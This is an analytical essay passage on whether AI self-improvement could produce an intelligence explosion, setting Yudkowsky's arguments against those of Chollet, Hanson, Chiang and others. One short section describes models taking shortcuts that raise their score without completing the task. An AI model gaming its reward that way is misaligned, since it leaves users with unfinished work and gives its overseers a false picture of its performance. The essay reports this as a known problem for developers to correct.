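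People can improve their knowledge and their methods, but they can't rewrite the brain's algorithms or even observe them. A person can picture an apple upside down without knowing how the brain does it. An AI might not have this limit. Suppose someone asks it for a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. If its own memory uses the old algorithm, it can install the new one and start its next task with a better memory.

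Yudkowsky compares this to reinvesting interest. If a bond pays $10 a year and the owner spends each payment, the total received after *t* years is *y* = *mt*, where *m* is the annual payment. If the owner buys more bonds with each payment, growth depends on the amount already accumulated. The equation becomes d*y*/d*t* = *my*, where *m* is now the interest rate, and the total grows exponentially. Human history already includes some reinvestment, since knowledge helps people find more knowledge, but the brain has hardly changed. Yudkowsky concludes that past trends are a poor guide to a future in which the thinker improves too, but he doesn't claim that an equation this simple describes a real AI.

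A system that can rewrite itself won't necessarily keep improving. A compiler, which turns the code people write into instructions a computer can run, might become 50% faster by optimising its own code, but the extra speed doesn't help it find more improvements. For this reason, Yudkowsky later identified the key issue as the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much ability a mind gains by using its ability to improve itself.

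In 2008 Yudkowsky expected a fully closed loop of AI self-improvement either to stop early or to take off within weeks or hours, because anything in between would need exactly the right rate of diminishing returns. AI developers have since sped up their research considerably, and neither has happened. But people still do part of the work, so the loop is not fully closed and his expectation has not yet been tested.

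### Chollet: ability depends on culture

Chollet, who created the Keras software for building neural networks, published the essay "The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion" in November 2017. Yudkowsky, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered it passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

Chollet argues that a brain is only one part of what makes someone intelligent. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive beyond a few days. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would probably have spoken one language with fewer than 5,000 words and never learned to read. Improving the brain alone would therefore be like speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and expecting the whole factory to produce more. No individual could build a human-level AI, but civilisation might, using books, computers and the work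 of countless people, and Chollet expects AI systems to contribute to that effort too.

Yudkowsky agrees that a mind needs experience of its environment but doubts that it necessarily needs a lot. AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google DeepMind, surpassed the best human Go players after three days of playing against itself, without studying any human games. If an AI could learn to control an octopus's body in three days, its need for experience would hardly slow it down. But Go has a perfect verifier, because the rules determine who has won. Nothing comparable can score a new scientific theory within seconds, so the example is weak evidence of how quickly a machine could replace what people learn from their culture.

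Chollet also cites a theorem that no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems. Yudkowsky replies that most problems in the real world have some regularity. Someone who always gives heads a 73% chance will do very well with one particular biased coin. Laplace's rule of succession is more general because it can learn the bias of any coin. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it gives heads a chance of (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2), so 150 heads and 75 tails lead to an estimate of 67%. But the rule misses repeating patterns such as heads, tails, tails, which a person would soon notice. A person is therefore a more general learner than the rule, and the theorem gives no reason why a machine could not be more general still.

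Chollet's other main argument is that science already improves itself but does not accelerate. Better tools and knowledge help scientists produce more of both, yet physics arguably advanced no more between 1950 and 2000 than between 1900 and 1950. Scientists need ever longer training and work in ever narrower fields, so steady progress takes more and more effort. Yudkowsky broadly agrees about recent science but blames bureaucracy and the limits of human brains. He also points out that the world economy has grown exponentially.

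The economic record shows that feedback can produce exponential growth. It is weaker evidence that acceleration can sustain itself, because the number of workers and researchers was also growing.

### Hanson: there is no general theory of getting better

Hanson accepts that machines may eventually surpass people at most mental tasks, but doubts that one machine could suddenly pull far ahead of everyone else. In *The Betterness Explosion*, he imagines someone who discovers a theory of how to be better at everything, uses it to become healthier, funnier, richer and more persuasive, then uses it to improve the theory itself, and soon rules the world. Nobody worries about this, because there is little reason to think such a theory exists. Hanson thinks "intelligence" is likewise a name for many separate abilities, and that raising it broadly requires improving most of them one by one.

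Hanson makes the same point about cities. The land around New York was worth about $28 trillion in 2006, largely because of the people and businesses there. He argues that a deep theory of cities would not be enough to create the same value on empty land, because cities work well when people have got thousands of details right. He expects minds to be similar. In a passage Muehlhauser quotes, Hanson adds that the overall design of AI systems had made only a modest difference to their performance in 60 years of research.

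Language models provide evidence for both sides. Training them on a single task, predicting text, improved many abilities at once, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that each ability has to be improved separately. But the text contains an enormous number of details that people worked out over centuries.

Chalmers also pointed out that self-improvement does not require every ability to rise together. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* suggests that even programming ability might consist of several skills, such as searching for code that meets certain requirements and testing it efficiently.

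### Engelbart's laboratory as a test case

Hanson's historical example is Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to make people better at solving problems, including how to build better computer tools. His team spent years doing this, and in 1968 it showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext, the linked text used on the web.

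If a small group could get far ahead by building tools that help build better tools, this team seemed ideally placed to do it. But it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubts that a few more brilliant ideas would have saved it, because useful tools also depend on thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky replies that the tools did not help with the hardest part of the work. Suppose Engelbart expected easier editing to make writers 20% more productive, but overestimated tenfold how much of their effort went into struggling with the typewriter. The real gain would be 2%, because the computer could not help them think of better arguments. Engelbart's team also relied mostly on advances made elsewhere. If it produced only 1% of the advances it used, becoming 50% more productive would speed up its overall progress by only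 0.5%.

The example can't settle the dispute, because Hanson and Yudkowsky would both expect that a small team with better tools but ordinary brains would not get far ahead. An AI that could take over the thinking would be a better test. Even so, Yudkowsky's second calculation applies to AI companies to the extent that they depend on outside suppliers for chips and electricity.

Ramez Naam made a similar argument about large firms in 2010, which Vinding recounts in *When Machines Improve Machines*. Naam pointed out that Intel uses computers to design faster chips, which go into the computers that design the next chips. The firm improved its products this way for decades without explosive growth. Hanson makes the same comparison in *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion* (Hanson and Hanania, 2023) and describes firms as existing "superintelligences" that improve only slowly. The comparison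 shows that feedback alone is not enough to produce explosive growth. But it does not cover Yudkowsky's case, in which the designers also improve, because Intel's engineers had the same kind of brain throughout.

### Chiang: cleverness has not made anyone cleverer

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang argued in a 2021 *New Yorker* essay, "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter", that being smart has not enabled anyone to make themselves smarter. He concluded that an intelligence explosion looks less plausible the more closely one examines its assumptions (reported in Olsen, *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*). Chiang thinks that recursive self-improvement does happen, but "at the level of human civilization as a whole" (quoted in de Vries, *Until Its Time Comes*).

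The economist Bryan Caplan makes a similar argument in *My Superintelligence Skepticism*. He writes that clever adults don't generally get cleverer with age, and that even those who spend their careers studying intelligence don't seem to raise their own. If they can't do it, he asks, who could? But these researchers couldn't rebuild their brains, so their failure is weak evidence about a machine that could change its own design.

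People also differ from one another much less than possible minds might. Yudkowsky notes that Einstein did not have a brain a hundred times larger than anyone else's. Einstein also could not have had a complex new ability that other people lacked. If such an ability needed ten genetic parts, each present in half the population, only one person in 1,024 would inherit all ten. Natural selection could hardly favour something that worked so rarely, so complex abilities tend to belong to nearly everyone or no one.

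Yudkowsky adds that the cleverest chimpanzee's failure to build a rocket did not mean people couldn't. This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that the cleverest person marks the limit of intelligence. But natural selection made people cleverer than chimpanzees, so the comparison doesn't show that a mind can make itself that much cleverer.

*Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) uses civilisation's success to reach the opposite conclusion from Chiang's. Hall agrees that individuals don't improve without limit, because they store memories slowly, have limited room for them, grow old and die. The scientific community has no obvious limit of this kind, and Hall argues that anyone who could build a human-level machine could also build one that works like the scientific community. If so, the machine could improve without any single mind in it making itself smarter, but it would still need experiments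 and other evidence from outside.

### Access to one's own mechanism

Developers can read, copy and change every weight in a model, and they could give a model the same access. In principle, this removes the limit that Yudkowsky considers decisive, but nobody knows which of the billions of weights to change to give a model better judgement. A person who could adjust every connection in their own brain would have the same problem.

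A learner can improve without understanding how it works. Training adjusts weights according to a score, much as natural selection improved brains. A machine can also test a change on a copy of itself and go back to the old version if the change fails, which nobody can do with their own brain. The Darwin Gödel Machine did this with its code, but it still needed a reliable way to tell which changes were improvements.

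### Fixed capacity

SF learned to recall 79 digits only by working around his short-term memory, which never grew. By contrast, a developer can build a model with more weights or run more copies of it on more chips. Hall calculated that if computers became 1,000 times faster in the ten years after the first human-level AI, the same software could read a book in a second and take a college course in ten minutes.

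More thinking does not produce proportionally more progress. In one online chess match, Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players who chose their moves jointly, with help from four chess masters. Yudkowsky uses the match to argue that one good mind can outperform a large group whose members communicate poorly. AI systems may communicate better than people, but copies of the same model tend to have similar ideas.

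Yudkowsky's own rough guesses imply strongly diminishing returns. He suggests that progress might be 50 times as fast if AI researchers thought 1,000 times as fast, but at most 5 times as fast if their computers were 1,000 times as fast instead. These guesses correspond to average elasticities of about 0.57 for thinking speed and at most 0.23 for computer speed, because 1,000 to the power 0.57 is about 50 and 1,000 to the power 0.23 is about 5. Greater capacity could still speed up progress greatly, although each further increase would require more chips and electricity.

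### Slow trials

A pupil may need months to find out whether a new way of studying works, but a program can mark thousands of a model's answers at once. Slow feedback is no longer much of an obstacle when testing whether a model can solve school mathematics problems.

Finding out whether a new training method is better can take a long time. Developers can try it on a small model first, but the result may not hold for a large one, which can take months to train. Other experiments depend on how fast cells grow or customers respond, so a machine that thinks faster will still have to wait. Yudkowsky expects faster researchers to adapt by choosing smaller experiments, which would help whenever they can answer the same question that way.

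Slow trials don't rule out acceleration. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. For example, if capability grew by 10% in the first year, 20% in the second, 30% in the third and so on, its growth rate would keep rising, but capability would be finite on every date.

### Gains that others can't copy

SF's skill took more than 200 hours to build. Good teaching can shorten the process, as it did for the runner who learned SF's system, but every learner still has to practise. Yudkowsky thinks human science is slow partly because each newborn has to start from scratch.

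Developers can copy a trained model exactly and run it on thousands of machines, so an improvement to one copy can reach all the others with little effort. People share improvements in a similar way through written knowledge, which may be why civilisation keeps improving even though individuals reach limits. A book can pass on a mathematical method in full but not the ease that comes from years of using it, whereas copying a model transfers both.

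Copying is less useful between different models. One model's weights generally don't work in a model with a different design, so developers have to train the new one, using code and data from earlier work. Even improvements in code may not carry over. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent for programming exercises barely helped two Claude models. Exact copies also share the original's mistakes, so checking one copy's work with another may not reveal them.

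### Effort, boredom and forgetting

People can concentrate on demanding practice for only a few hours a day, and many give up. A model can keep training for as long as someone pays for the computing power. That cost is a different kind of limit from fatigue, because a company can buy more chips but can't give a student more hours of concentration.

Models can still act as if they aren't making an effort. They may guess instead of checking, or find a shortcut that raises their score without completing the task. A person may do this out of boredom, while a model may do it because the shortcut earns as much reward as careful work. Developers can correct the reward if they notice the problem.

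Forgetting remains a problem too. Learning mathematics by imitation made one model worse on most other tests. Developers can keep the old weights, but this doesn't restore what the new model lost. Many models also learn nothing lasting from ordinary use, because their weights don't change. Written notes can help, as they did for hyperagents, but a model has to find the right note and apply it, whereas a practised person often doesn't need one.

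### Why evolution may have left few easy improvements

Memory drills may instead have failed because the brain has few easy improvements left. In "The Wisdom of Nature" (2009), Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg propose a test for any supposed human enhancement: if it would make people better off, why haven't they already evolved that way?

Three kinds of explanation could account for why evolution has not already produced a trait that seems like an improvement. Conditions may have changed since the existing trait evolved. For example, a brain that used more energy could have been dangerous when food was scarce but would do little harm now. People may also want something that natural selection does not favour, such as a happier life with fewer children. Or evolution may have been unable to reach the better design. It works through small changes, each of which must leave the animal able to survive,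 and so it never produced animals with wheels or steel bones.

Working-memory training has trouble passing this test. If a few weeks of remembering letters could improve general reasoning without drawbacks, people whose brains made the same adjustment in response to everyday demands would have had an advantage, and selection should have made the adjustment common. This does not prove that the drills can't work, but it is a reason to doubt a large and easy gain.

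The argument is weaker against more radical changes to the brain. Human brains are about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, and most of that growth is recent in evolutionary terms. In *New report*, Yudkowsky takes the growth as evidence that each further increase in size became more valuable for survival and reproduction, presumably because the brain's wiring was improving too. If so, evolution had not run out of improvements just before modern humans appeared. But this evidence concerns reproductive success rather than problem-solving ability, so it can't show how much cleverer a larger artificial mind would be.

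The argument also does not apply directly to AI, because natural selection has not had millions of years to remove a language model's obvious faults. The computing power needed to match GPT-2 has fallen steeply since 2019, which shows that there were plenty of improvements left to find.

A similar argument could apply to parts of the technology that engineers have already searched thoroughly for improvements. Anyone who proposes a simple way to speed up a heavily used calculation should ask why nobody is using it already. The reason may be that the calculation is new, that testing the change is expensive, or that nobody had looked in the right place. AlphaEvolve still found a faster way to do one of the calculations used to train Gemini, so even experienced engineers can miss improvements.

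### What a few weeks of training resembles

Even without the evolutionary argument, the inference from brain training to AI compares two very different kinds of change. Twenty sessions of dual n-back took about 11 hours, or about one ten-thousandth of the roughly 117,000 hours that a 20-year-old who sleeps eight hours a night has been awake. The training also did not change the brain's basic design.

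| Change to a person | Closest change to a model |
|---|---|
| Advice to consider how often similar events happen | An instruction in the prompt |
| A few weeks of memory drills | Light extra training |
| Years of schooling | Long training on many subjects |
| Evolution of a different brain | Designing and training a new model |

These matches are loose, since advice can change a person's memory while a prompt leaves a model's weights unchanged. But they help explain why the human trials provide little evidence about building a successor. Nobody has redesigned a person's brain, raised that person with improved teaching and then asked them to design the next brain, and we can't infer what would happen if someone did from the failure of a drill to raise adult intelligence.

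Light training sometimes has wider effects on models than on people. In one case, training on a small set of mostly non-mathematical examples made a model better at correcting mathematical errors. Hanson allows for such cases in *The Betterness Explosion*, pointing out that taking someone off a drug that clouds their thinking can improve many abilities at once. The model may have had a similar fault, because it could already correct errors but often failed to try. Healthy adults may have fewer such faults. If this explains the difference, broad gains from light training will become rarer as developers fix the obvious problems in their models.

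The designers of the human programmes may be a better guide to AI development than the trainees. Revising a forecasting course resembles revising a training method, since in both cases someone changes the procedure and measures what learners can do afterwards. The Good Judgment Project's yearly revisions brought no clear gains, and CFAR had too few participants to tell which changes helped. More intelligent trainees would not have solved CFAR's problem, and AI developers who could test a new training method only once or twice would face the same problem however intelligent their model was.
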